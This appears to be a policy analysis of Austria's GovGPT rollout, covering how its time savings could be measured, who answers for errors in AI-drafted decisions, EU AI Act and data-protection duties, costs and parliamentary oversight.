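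The averages are less helpful in small offices. If one of five employees leaves and the other four each save the British average with GovGPT, they gain 104 minutes a day to cover 480 minutes of work. They would still have to find more than six hours a day or leave some of the work undone. The government can therefore reasonably expect GovGPT to ease the loss of staff, but the British figures don't justify planning to manage without those employees.

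### How Austria could measure it

GovGPT reaches the ministries one after another, so those that start later can serve as a comparison group. Evaluators would measure the same work in both groups before and after the first group gets the tool, and then calculate

effect = (after − before, with GovGPT) − (after − before, without GovGPT)

Suppose offices with GovGPT cut the working time for a certain type of reply from 10 hours to 8.5, while offices still waiting for it go from 10 hours to 9.5, perhaps because a new form has simplified the work for everyone. The effect is (8.5 − 10) − (9.5 − 10) = −1, so GovGPT saves one hour. A before-and-after comparison of only the offices with GovGPT would have put the saving at 1.5 hours.

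This only works if both groups would have developed in the same way without GovGPT, which is doubtful for whole ministries. The Chancellery and the Ministry of Finance went first, and departments that start early may have better IT or keener managers. Drawing lots within a ministry would be more reliable. For example, a ministry with 60 offices could give GovGPT to 30 of them in January and to the other 30 in April, so nobody would have to go without it for long. Drawing lots by office is better than by person because colleagues share drafts, so someone without GovGPT could still benefit from it.

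Pilot users were already active in all ministries in July, so evaluators would have to leave them out or count their offices separately. The government also wants to finish introducing AI in the electronic file by the end of 2026. If an office gets both tools in the same month, evaluators can't tell which one saved time. The older assistant, KI-SUN, is less of a problem because both groups have had it since 2024.

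The evaluation should measure working hours per completed case, including the time superiors spend on corrections. The number of days until a reply goes out is easier to find in the electronic file, but it can include long waits for another ministry. Independent experts should also grade a sample of the replies without knowing which offices had GovGPT, because an office could look faster just by checking less. Freedom of Information Act requests and parliamentary questions would be good cases to measure because they are frequent and have a clear beginning and end.

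The number of cases matters as well. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

n = 16 × (s / d)²

where s is the typical spread of working times (the standard deviation) and d is the difference the evaluators want to detect. With this many cases, they have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If the spread is half the average working time, a saving of 5.4 percent requires about 1,400 cases per group, and a saving of 1.9 percent about 11,400. Cases from the same office tend to resemble each other, so the real numbers would be higher. A single small ministry could therefore miss a modest saving entirely, while several large ones together could probably detect it.

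Narrower tools are easier to assess. The government plans to test AI that helps employees enter and check travel receipts, and federal staff make about 1.3 million business trips a year, according to APA-OTS. If the tool saved five minutes per trip, it would save about 108,000 hours a year, or the equivalent of about 60 full-time posts. Evaluators could check the time saved per trip by timing employees as they process a few hundred receipts.

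Time to evaluate GovGPT is running out, because the comparison group shrinks with every ministry that joins. Ministries that are still waiting would have to record their working times before they get the tool, since nobody can reconstruct them reliably afterwards. Staff may fear that these records will be used to monitor them. When a member of the Bundestag asked how much time the digital ministry's leadership spends with chatbots, the German government replied that it does not collect such personal data. An evaluation would need only totals for each office to compare the groups, not data on individuals.

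## Who answers for errors when AI reads case files

Employees have to check whatever GovGPT writes, and a person remains responsible. In their March paper from Tulln, published by Digital Austria, the heads of the ministries also called for quality-assured procedures with a "human in the loop", a person who reviews a result before it takes effect. In a written answer to members of parliament in September 2025, *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz im Ressortbereich* (Stocker, 2025), the chancellor had already named false information and bias as risks of AI tools and said it was especially important for employees to reflect critically.

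The members had also asked how the government would keep AI from issuing regulations and formal decisions. A formal decision (Bescheid) settles one person's case, for example by refusing a permit. Stocker replied that only people decide on the purpose, content and wording of legal norms, which he defined as general rules. That covers regulations but not formal decisions, where AI in case files matters most. For those, only the general principle of the human in the loop remains.

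Under Austria's administrative procedure law, an authorised official must approve every written decision, and the citizen's copy carries that official's name. The authority answers to the citizen for a wrong decision, and the official answers to his or her superiors. The BRZ is responsible for running the system, and Mistral has no part in the decision. It is therefore fairly clear who is legally answerable for an error, but the official who signs may not have a realistic chance of noticing it.

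### Invented statements and omissions

A language model can invent a date or a section number because it fits the pattern of the text. A suspicious employee can look it up. An omission from a summary is harder to find because the employee has nothing to look up and would have to read the original, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

A summary can also leave out the limits on a statement, so that "the applicant may work up to ten hours a week" becomes "the applicant may work". Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee measured this kind of error in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They checked 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten language models for conclusions broader than the originals supported. Three of the models, including GPT-4o, drew overly broad conclusions in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In a direct comparison,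 the odds of a broad generalization were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Most models made the error even when explicitly asked for accuracy, so a careful prompt is not a reliable remedy.

The models date from early 2025 or before, and scientific articles differ from case files. GovGPT may do better, but the BRZ does not seem to have published an error rate for it.

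People overlook things too. In the small British test, report summaries written with Copilot were more accurate than those employees wrote without it. An official who skims 200 pages before a meeting may well miss more than the model does.

### How well people check

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they know enough to see that it is wrong, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Fluent answers probably make it worse, since readers often take good style as a sign of careful work.

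In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested automation bias with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor worked through six cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. Half received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85 percent in the first group and about 73 percent in the second, although the doctors were free to ignore the advice.

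The study is small, and doctors working under time pressure differ from officials reading case files. But the participants had more AI training than most civil servants are likely to get, and the model's errors still affected their judgement. People who have learned in training that a model can be wrong may still miss its errors.

Rare errors may be even harder to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of summaries leave out something important. About 36 percent of employees (0.98 to the power of 50) would then find nothing important missing from their first 50 summaries, and they might reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. Yet 1,000 summaries would contain about 20 important omissions, and if employees caught 70 percent of them, about six would remain.

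Checking works better when the task is designed for it. According to BRZ's magazine, the BRZ is using AI to transcribe about 500,000 scanned pages of handwritten soil records for the Ministry of Finance, and soil assessors validate, correct and release the results in a purpose-built program. They can compare each entry with the handwriting. A summary can't be checked entry by entry, because one sentence may cover thirty pages. Ministries could instead have a second person read a random sample of files in full and count what the summaries missed. This would take time but give them an error rate for their own documents.

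### From drafts to files, parliament and the public

The applications on LLM as a Service differ in how many people see a result before it has consequences.

| Application | What it produces | Who can catch an error first | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovGPT | Drafts, summaries, answers from uploaded documents | The employee who asked | In use |
| AI in the electronic file | Summaries of and answers about case files | The case worker, then whoever approves the decision | Rollout planned to the end of 2026 |
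| KAPA | Draft answers to parliamentary questions, with sources | The officials who prepare the answer, then the minister | In preparation in September 2026 |
| ida | Answers to the public | Only the citizen | In use since August 2026 |
| Planned agents | Completed steps in a process | Depends on where the process stops for approval | No date |

With GovGPT, employees usually choose the documents themselves and often know them. That is less likely with AI in the electronic file. In its September announcement on APA-OTS, Pröll's office described three functions. Employees can ask how to use the file system, search a team's shared documents, or ask about a particular case file. A mistake about a case file can affect somebody's rights, whereas a mistake about how to use the system wastes a few minutes.

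Pröll's office recommends the case-file chat especially for large proceedings, covering for a colleague and taking over new tasks. Help is most valuable in these situations, but they are also where the employee knows the file least and is least likely to notice a gap.

The first step was due to begin in the Chancellery at the end of August, but in late September the office wrote that the rollout would start in the coming weeks. The plan includes training documents and videos, as well as webinars for lead users, who presumably pass on what they learn. It is unclear how many offices had the functions by early December.

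KAPA is meant for officials who answer parliamentary questions. They upload the question as a PDF, and the system extracts the individual questions and drafts an answer to each from the documents provided. It shows the sources and any quotations for each answer. The official can then export the draft to Word and finish it there. The BRZ tested the idea with the ministry responsible for housing, arts, culture, media and sport and considers its usefulness proven. It does not seem to have published how often the drafts were wrong.

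Showing sources helps guard against invented statements, because an official can compare the answer with the quotation, but it does little against omissions. If a member of parliament asks how many complaints a ministry received and one department's figures are missing from the uploaded documents, the total will be too low even though every cited source is correct. KAPA is also meant to search earlier answers, so it could repeat an old mistake in a new answer. Members of parliament use these questions to oversee the government and can rarely check the files themselves.

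Citizens use the public chatbot ida without going through an official, so the government limits what it can do. It answers general questions from the published content of two official websites and shows its sources. According to the August launch release on APA-OTS, it has no access to personal accounts, registers or files, and it cannot submit applications, issue decisions or give legally binding information. Specialists tested it for several weeks with more than 4,600 questions. Pröll's office did not publish how many answers were wrong but acknowledged that some could be incomplete or incorrect. Because the answers are not binding, a citizen who misses a deadline after relying on a wrong answer would probably bear most of the risk.

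These limits are likely to loosen. An amendment to the procedure law is meant to let people submit applications through chatbots, if the authority offers this and they expressly confirm the content first. Eventually, Pröll wants every user of ID Austria, the state's electronic identity, to have a personal agent for dealing with the authorities.

The government plans agents for narrowly defined processes within the administration. Because agents act on their own, an error can take effect before anyone reads it. A wrong reminder about a missing document is easy to correct, but an error in closing a case or stopping a payment is not, so a person should approve such steps first. The Bundeskanzleramt promises a final human decision in the March cabinet paper's passage on agents for citizens, but the ministers have not publicly listed the steps an internal agent may take alone.

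### When a summary leaves out an objection

Suppose a man applies to a federal office for a permit. On 2 March the office tells him that it plans to refuse the permit because a safety certificate is missing, and gives him two weeks to comment. On 12 March he replies that he sent the certificate in January, attached to an email.

In April a colleague takes over the 180-page file. She asks the AI for the main points and learns that the office told the applicant about the missing certificate on 2 March and that the period for comment ended on 16 March. Both statements are correct, but the answer omits the objection. She has GovGPT draft a refusal, improves the wording and passes it to her superior, who approves it.

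The colleague could have noticed the error by looking through the list of incoming letters, which takes a minute or two. Her superior had a coherent draft and would have found the problem only by opening the file. The BRZ's logs may show that she asked a question, but an ordinary entry would not show that the answer was incomplete.

The applicant has the best chance of noticing the error, because he knows what he wrote. The decision must give reasons, and these will not address his objection. He can inspect the file and usually has four weeks to file a complaint, which goes to an administrative court unless the office first corrects its own decision. He can succeed by showing that the office ignored a relevant submission and based its refusal on a wrong fact, without proving that AI was involved.

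A person who suffers a financial loss because an official acted unlawfully and at fault can claim compensation from the state, but generally not for a loss they could have prevented by complaining in time. The state can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. No Austrian court seems to have ruled on whether relying on an unchecked AI summary is grossly negligent.

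These remedies are quite strong, but they depend on someone having a reason to complain. If the summary had omitted a document that counted against the applicant, he would have received the permit and probably not complained. Unless a neighbour or another party had rights in the case, the error might never be noticed. Court cases alone would therefore make the tool look more reliable than it is.

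### When the AI Act treats a tool as high-risk

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, so the same Mistral model can be part of both a lightly regulated writing assistant and a high-risk system. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists tools for managing workers and some tools that determine access to essential public services as high-risk. The act's own detailed list includes systems that authorities use to assess whether someone is entitled to essential benefits or to help examine asylum and visa applications.

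GovGPT is a general office assistant and normally falls outside the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. AI that works with electronic case files is harder to classify. Even in a listed area, the act exempts a system that only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares an assessment, if it poses no significant risk and does not profile people. The EU's legislators gave file handling, including indexing, searching and text processing, as an example. A system that summarizes files for a case worker can therefore be exempt, even in a benefits office, but one that recommends whether to grant the benefit probably cannot.

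The boundary depends on use as well as design. A ministry that officially turned GovGPT into a tool for assessing benefit claims would change the tool's purpose and could take on the duties of a provider, the body legally responsible for the system. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, an alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss. Some of these questions therefore remain open.

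A provider that relies on the exemption has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the Commission wanted to abolish the registration requirement, but Parliament and the member states refused. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk rules, kept the requirement in a simpler form.

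The permit in the example would probably not be on the high-risk list, so an error can reach a formal decision through a system that the act's strictest rules do not cover. Those rules would require the system to be designed so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. They would also require the authority to tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to help decide their cases.

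The dates below follow the amended act and the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

| Duty | Date | Relevance here |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff competence in AI | 2 February 2025; softer wording since 27 July 2026 | All ministries that use GovGPT |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | ida |
| Mark generated content in machine-readable form | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August | ida; probably GovGPT from the later date |
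| Meet the requirements for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | New systems for benefits or asylum, for example |
| Bring authorities' older high-risk systems into line | 2 August 2030 | Systems in use before December 2027 |

In the amended text, the 2030 deadline for public authorities applies to high-risk systems already in use, though Cooley gives it as the deadline for their high-risk systems in general. A new system launched in 2028 would have to comply from the start, while one launched before December 2027 would have more than two extra years to comply unless its design changes significantly.

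### Training, guidelines and labels

Until July 2026, the act required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI competence among their staff. They now have to take measures that support AI competence, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The change took effect one week after GovGPT's launch. The federal training academy's courses on AI tools, data protection, ethics and impact assessments probably satisfy the new requirement.

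It is unclear whether any Austrian ministry requires employees to take a course before they can open GovGPT, as Germany's economics ministry does for KIPITZ. The Chancellery has published a practical guide to ethics and AI in the administration, and the ministries agreed in Tulln to draw up common AI guidelines. For case files, the most useful guideline would be a concrete rule, such as that nobody may refuse an application on the basis of a summary without having read the applicant's own letters.

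The labelling duties will do little for someone who receives a letter drafted with GovGPT. The duty to disclose a chatbot applies to people who interact with the system directly, and the machine-readable mark is meant for software. Copying plain text into a letter may also remove the mark. A separate duty covers AI-written texts published to inform the public, but it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility. Answers drafted with KAPA should normally meet that condition.

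The government has promised to label AI systems and interactions clearly and consistently, but apparently not every letter or decision that an employee prepared with AI. Labeling all of them would be of limited use, because the label would not distinguish polishing a sentence from summarizing the evidence, which matters much more. A note in the file that the official relied on an AI summary would be more informative.

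Austria's Court of Audit, the independent body that examines public spending, warned in *Vertrauenswürdige KI in der Bundesverwaltung* (Rechnungshof, 2025) that the administration could lose the public's trust if accountability and traceability are poor. A person who later learns from the file that AI summarized the case may trust the office less than one who knew from the start.

### Personal data in requests and libraries

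The AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in force. Keeping the data at the BRZ makes compliance easier, but a ministry still needs a legal basis for processing personal data and may use them only for compatible purposes. It must also keep them accurate and delete them when it no longer needs them.

Personal libraries are a likely weak point. If an employee uploads twenty case files to compare them, GovGPT holds a second copy of each, which may stay in the library after the ministry deletes the original from its official system. The government has published a storage limit of 90 days for cleaned chat histories from ida, but no time limit for GovGPT.

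The regulation also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. A decision based on a GovGPT draft does not fall under this restriction if an official really examines the draft. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a bank relies on it heavily. The ruling does not directly apply to summaries, but it suggests that an official's signature may not be enough to avoid the restriction if officials routinely adopt AI recommendations without examining them.

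### Are prompts and answers official records?

Austria's Freedom of Information Act, in force since 1 September 2025, gives people access to existing records that serve official purposes, whatever their form, unless an exception applies. A stored GovGPT chat about a ministry's work appears to be such a record. But the exceptions cover, among other things, the preparation of decisions and other people's personal data, so a ministry could often withhold some or all of the text.

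No published ruling seems to settle whether prompts and answers count as official records. A party to the case can normally inspect an answer that an employee has put into the case file. Access to a chat that exists only in GovGPT is less certain, and impossible once the BRZ has deleted it, so the deletion rules partly determine what citizens can request.

The government names answering freedom of information requests as a good use for AI in the electronic file. If an official asks the system for every document on a subject and the search misses some, the ministry will unknowingly give an incomplete answer. The person asking can hardly notice, because they do not know what the files contain. A conventional search by file number and keyword should therefore remain part of the procedure.

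### Could usage logs monitor employees?

If the BRZ's logs contain the text of requests, a superior could technically see who needs help with simple letters or who asks about changing jobs. Even without the text, the logs could show how often someone uses GovGPT.

Austrian civil service law prohibits control measures that violate human dignity. It also broadly limits when an individual's use of office IT may be analysed to protecting the systems and investigating a well-founded suspicion of serious misconduct. Routine performance checks based on GovGPT logs would be hard to reconcile with these rules. An AI system that a ministry used to evaluate employees' behaviour or performance from the logs would also fall in a high-risk area under the AI Act. No agreement with the staff representatives on the use of GovGPT's logs appears to be public.

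Deleting everything quickly would protect employees, but it would make errors harder to investigate. In the permit case, the court might want to know whether the AI left out the objection or the official overlooked it. The office could save the AI's summary in the case file whenever an official relies on it for a decision, and delete ordinary chats after a short time. The applicant could then see what the official had read, and the office would not need a permanent record of everything the official typed.

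## What it costs and who checks it

The Austrian government has apparently not published a price for GovGPT. The closest figure is for LLM as a Service, the BRZ's shared installation of language models. The Chancellery planned to spend 1 million euros on operating it in 2027 and 1.3 million in 2028, according to Parliament's *Budgetanfragebeantwortung (22/SABBA)* (2026), a set of written answers from July to budget questions.

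The Chancellery's million euros a year comes to 50 euros for each of the 20,000 employees who had access in September, or less than 6 euros if all 180,000 federal employees get it. That is cheap compared with Copilot, which Microsoft introduced for businesses at 30 dollars per user per month. But the comparison makes GovGPT look cheaper than it is, because the million covers only the Chancellery's spending on operation. It may not cover buying graphics processors, developing the interface or helping users, and other ministries may pay for some of this from their own budgets.

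### What the budget papers show

Until recently the Chancellery spent little on AI. Stocker told members of parliament in September 2025 that it had spent 2.78 million euros from 2019 to mid-2025, or about 430,000 euros a year, on strategy projects, studies, pilots, a chatbot and work on the electronic file. For 2025 it planned only about 284,000 euros, which probably did not pay for an installation that was running by the start of 2026. It is unclear who paid for it.

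The Public AI programme as a whole gets far more, but two sources give different figures. According to APA-OTS's *Pröll zu Digi-Budget* (2026), a June release by the state secretary's office, the government plans an additional 6 million euros for Public AI in 2027 and 8.5 million in 2028. The news agency APA reported 15.7 million and 19.5 million on the same day, in News.at's *Digitalisierungsbudget steigt wieder* (2026). The smaller sums are probably a supplement, and the rest probably comes from the general digital budget of 106 million euros in 2027, but neither text explains the difference.

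| Amount in euros | Period | What it pays for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.78 million | 2019 to mid-2025 | The Chancellery's AI activities | Stocker |
| about 284,000 | 2025 (planned) | The Chancellery's AI activities | Stocker |
| 1 million; 1.3 million | 2027; 2028 | Operating LLM as a Service | Parliament |
| 6 million; 8.5 million | 2027; 2028 | Additional money for Public AI | APA-OTS |
| 15.7 million; 19.5 million | 2027; 2028 | Public AI | News.at |

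In March, the ministers promised to pay for the programme from their regular budgets, without additional demands on the federal budget. The "additional" millions three months later are hard to reconcile with that promise, but they may not break it. The ministers were referring to budgets and spending frameworks they had already adopted, and the new money may fit within those limits. Even if it does, Public AI has an extra cost that a reader of the March paper might not have expected.

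Costs are also likely to rise with use. ID Austria, the state's electronic identity system, grew from one million users in 2023 to six million, and News.at reported that this growth made its licence fees and operating costs much higher. GovGPT may avoid licence fees if its Mistral model has an open licence, but more users still need more computing power.

### Does the programme pay for itself?

In theory, small time savings would cover the cost. If an hour of an official's time costs 50 euros (an assumption), the 15.7 million euros for 2027 equal 314,000 working hours, or less than two hours a year for each of the 180,000 employees. If only the present 20,000 users saved time, each would need to save about four minutes per working day, less than half the saving in the most pessimistic reading of the British Copilot trial. The 15.7 million euros also pay for other parts of the programme, so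 the savings needed to cover GovGPT alone would be smaller.

The time GovGPT saves reduces federal spending only if the government spends less on staff. The government plans to leave posts empty whether or not GovGPT works.

Pröll's office wants to put 20 percent of the savings from unfilled posts back into digital projects, about 108 million euros by 2030, which implies total savings of some 540 million. It says digitalisation makes these savings possible. But an empty post saves a salary even if the remaining staff work longer hours or respond more slowly, so the figure doesn't show that the software works.

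In the same release, the office expects investments of up to 15 million euros in dadeX to make possible savings of up to 160 million euros within two years. DadeX is a system for exchanging data between official registers. The office gives no such estimate for Public AI.

The cuts will also be uneven. The staffing plan in the July budget answers keeps the Interior Ministry at 39,559 posts until 2031 and reduces the Defence Ministry's 21,842 by only 508. The Chancellery is to lose 67 of 1,179, or almost 6 percent. If other departments with mostly office jobs face similar cuts, the pressure to save time will be greatest where GovGPT is most useful.

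### Who pays when ministries stay away?

The cabinet paper published by the Bundeskanzleramt left the billing model for the Chancellery to develop later with the ministries and the BRZ. It requires charges to reflect use transparently and each ministry to pay the costs it causes, which is a principle of Austrian budget law. Prices should be competitive with the market. The paper also rules out a blanket right to opt out. No finished billing model appears to be public.

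These conditions are hard to meet together, because most of the cost of a data centre does not depend on use. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose the servers and the people who run them cost 1.2 million euros a year, and each request costs one more cent, mainly for electricity. Three ministries send 40 million requests a year, or about nine per working day for each of 20,000 users. To cover its costs, the BRZ has to charge

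price per request = fixed costs / number of requests + 1 cent

The price per request is then 3 + 1 = 4 cents. A commercial supplier charges 4.5 cents, so the BRZ is competitive. Then a ministry with 10 million requests leaves because it still has a contract for another product. The other two now have to cover the same 1.2 million euros with 30 million requests, so the price rises to 5 cents. If a second ministry, also with 10 million requests, switches to the commercial supplier, which is now cheaper, the last one pays 7 cents per request.

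The second ministry's decision saves it money, since it pays 450,000 euros instead of 500,000. But the BRZ's costs fall by only 100,000 euros, so the state as a whole pays 350,000 euros more than before. This is the best argument against a general opt-out.

A common solution is to charge each ministry a fixed annual fee, perhaps based on its number of office staff, plus a small charge for actual use. In the example, the use charge would be one cent, so no ministry would have a reason to ration cheap requests. However, a ministry with few users would pay for capacity it hardly needs, and might reasonably object that it did not cause those costs.

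About one federal employee in nine is connected so far, so few requests share the fixed costs. A price that covered all costs would therefore be highest early in the rollout, when the government wants people to try the tool. The BRZ has no basic funding to cover the shortfall if it charges less. The Chancellery's money for LLM as a Service may be meant for this, in which case other ministries could be getting GovGPT below cost for now. That would be a reasonable way to start, but ministries should know the later price before they give up their own systems.

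### The Court of Audit's findings

Before GovGPT existed, the Court of Audit (Rechnungshof) had criticised how the administration planned and paid for AI. Its report *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025) covers the BRZ and four ministries, including the Chancellery and the Ministry of Finance. The auditors carried out their examination between March and June 2024. They looked mainly at the years 2021 to 2023 and did not test the software itself.

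The government's 2021 AI strategy contained 64 measures, most of them vague. It did not clearly assign them to ministries or link them to a budget. None of the four ministries had an internal AI strategy, although some were already using AI. There were many committees but no overall steering at the federal level.

None of the four ministries had a separate AI budget either. AI was usually part of a larger IT project, and they could only partly tell the auditors what share of the costs it accounted for. The auditors also found that the Ministry of Finance had paid the full price of a survey of AI applications before the work was complete. Only that ministry had staff with specialised AI training, such as data scientists. The ministries relied on outside staff especially for developing and running AI applications.

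The findings on risk were the most worrying. The ministries reported 35 AI applications and projects, 13 of them in regular use, and described them in 20 documents. Only one document classified AI-specific risks, and it concerned a feasibility test. None mentioned AI-specific standards or certificates. The BRZ had good practices for developing AI, but following them in customers' projects was voluntary.

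The Court recommended a standard procedure for AI projects, with risk assessments, recognised standards and rules for a system's whole life cycle. It also wanted binding rules for employees, including a requirement to label AI-generated content, and more training. The table compares the points most relevant to GovGPT with later developments.

| Finding in 2024 | What has happened since | What still seems to be missing |
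|---|---|---|
| No overall steering | Common roadmap and shared infrastructure; Pröll coordinates | Power to give ministries orders |
| No separate AI budget | Amounts for Public AI and LLM as a Service | An amount for GovGPT |
| Almost no written risk classifications | Ministers promised approval procedures and traceable logs | A published risk assessment for GovGPT |
| No binding rules for staff in three ministries and the BRZ | Ministries agreed to write common guidelines; the Chancellery drafted an AI strategy | Published binding rules |

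The government has clearly made progress on coordination. Progress on the rest is harder to judge, because ministries may have unpublished risk assessments and rules. A shared tool should at least make the Court's advice easier to follow, since one thorough assessment of GovGPT could serve every department.

The Court can return to the subject, because its remit covers everything public bodies do that has financial effects. It has already audited the BRZ, and it could compare invoices with usage figures to assess what a ministry got for its money. But such an audit would take time. The auditors finished their work on site in June 2024 and published the report a year later. At that pace, the report on an audit that started now would appear in early 2028.

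### The digital officers and their half-yearly report

For now, the closest supervision comes from the ministries' chief digital officers. Under the November 2025 cabinet paper from the Bundeskanzleramt, their task force coordinates and monitors the digital sovereignty measures, together with a planned structure called GovTech-Austria. According to Digital Austria (2026), the officers also review the AI roadmap from Tulln, where the ministries wanted clear priorities instead of many parallel projects.

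These officers can probably see delays, faults and prices earlier than anyone outside. As customers of the BRZ, they also have a reason to complain if the service is slow or expensive. But they are checking projects that their own departments run, and their reviews do not appear to be public. They aren't fully independent of the BRZ either. On 1 June 2026, 37 BRZ workers were on loan to the Chancellery's digital section, which deals with the BRZ as a customer. Such loans are a normal way to get specialists, but the section should not leave them to judge the BRZ's prices or performance.

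The cabinet paper also requires a progress report every six months, first to the state secretary and then to the National Council, the lower house of parliament. Nationalrat's *Handlungsbedarf zur Stärkung der digitalen Souveränität der österreichischen Verwaltung* (2025), a resolution of 12 December, calls for the government to report on progress and also to show whether the measures work. The vote was unanimous, according to parliament's minutes.

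Pröll sent the first report at the end of May 2026. The Greens complained that it was late, according to Parliament's record of the debate. It was late if the six months ran from the cabinet paper, which would make it due on 12 May, but not if they ran from the resolution, which would make it due on 12 June. Pröll told the Federal Council that the report also identifies measures still under review, some because the government is waiting for EU legislation.

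The second report would be due between late November and mid-December, depending on how one counts. As of early December, there is no public sign of it, and the text of the first seems hard to find too. The ministries are reporting on themselves, and the subject is sovereignty, so a report could be accurate and still omit GovGPT's errors and costs. However, the resolution's request for evidence that the measures work gives members a good reason to ask for usage figures and measured results.

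### Questions from parliament

Members of parliament can ask the government about GovGPT. Stocker answered a question on AI spending exactly two months after it was asked and gave the total to the cent. The operating cost of LLM as a Service also became public because a member asked about digital sovereignty.

Other questions produced little information. In May 2026, the chancellor answered a question about switching to open-source software by referring to the coming half-yearly report (Parliament, 2026). In July, the Green MP Süleyman Zorba complained that his party had asked every ministry about its digital plans and its payments for non-European software, and only one had given a concrete answer.

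Zorba (2026) also criticised the government for spending just 1 million euros on digital independence while its licence payments to non-European companies rise by a quarter. The Chancellery's budget for these payments does rise by about a quarter, from about 1.9 million euros in 2027 to 2.4 million in 2028, though these sums can include hardware and services. But 1 million euros is not a fair total for digital independence, because the Chancellery gave it only as the cost of LLM as a Service, one example of how it puts digital sovereignty into practice, and did not give an overall figure.

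Narrow questions would probably work best, such as how many employees used GovGPT in October, what the BRZ charged each ministry for it, and which model it runs on. A minister can still answer vaguely, and members of parliament have no access to the logs to check the answer.

### Regulators and staff representatives

The data protection authority can examine the system in much more depth, but only its handling of personal data. It can investigate a complaint or start its own inquiry, demand information from a ministry or the BRZ, and order them to change or stop unlawful processing. It could find out what the logs contain and how long uploaded files stay in a library. It has no power to judge whether GovGPT is worth its price, and Austrian law does not allow it to fine public authorities. No decision by the authority on GovGPT appears to be public.

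The data protection authority's role may grow. When the Chancellery answered the budget questions in July, it was still drafting the law to name Austria's supervisors under the EU's AI Act, and the country was almost a year late in naming them. Under the draft, existing regulators would enforce the act in their own fields, and bodies such as the data protection authority would take over some of the areas that have no regulator yet. The Chancellery planned 1.2 million euros for this in 2027, more than for running LLM as a Service. It is unclear whether the bill has since reached parliament.

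Staff representatives have the best view of daily work because employees can tell them whether GovGPT helps, whether managers push people to use it, and whether anyone has time to check its answers. The ministers promised to involve them, but the promise appears in a passage about building up employees' AI skills, so a ministry could read it as covering little more than training. Austrian law also generally requires a ministry to seek their agreement before it introduces a system that processes more than basic personal data about employees. Whether GovGPT does this depends largely on what the BRZ logs, which the representatives would first have to find out.
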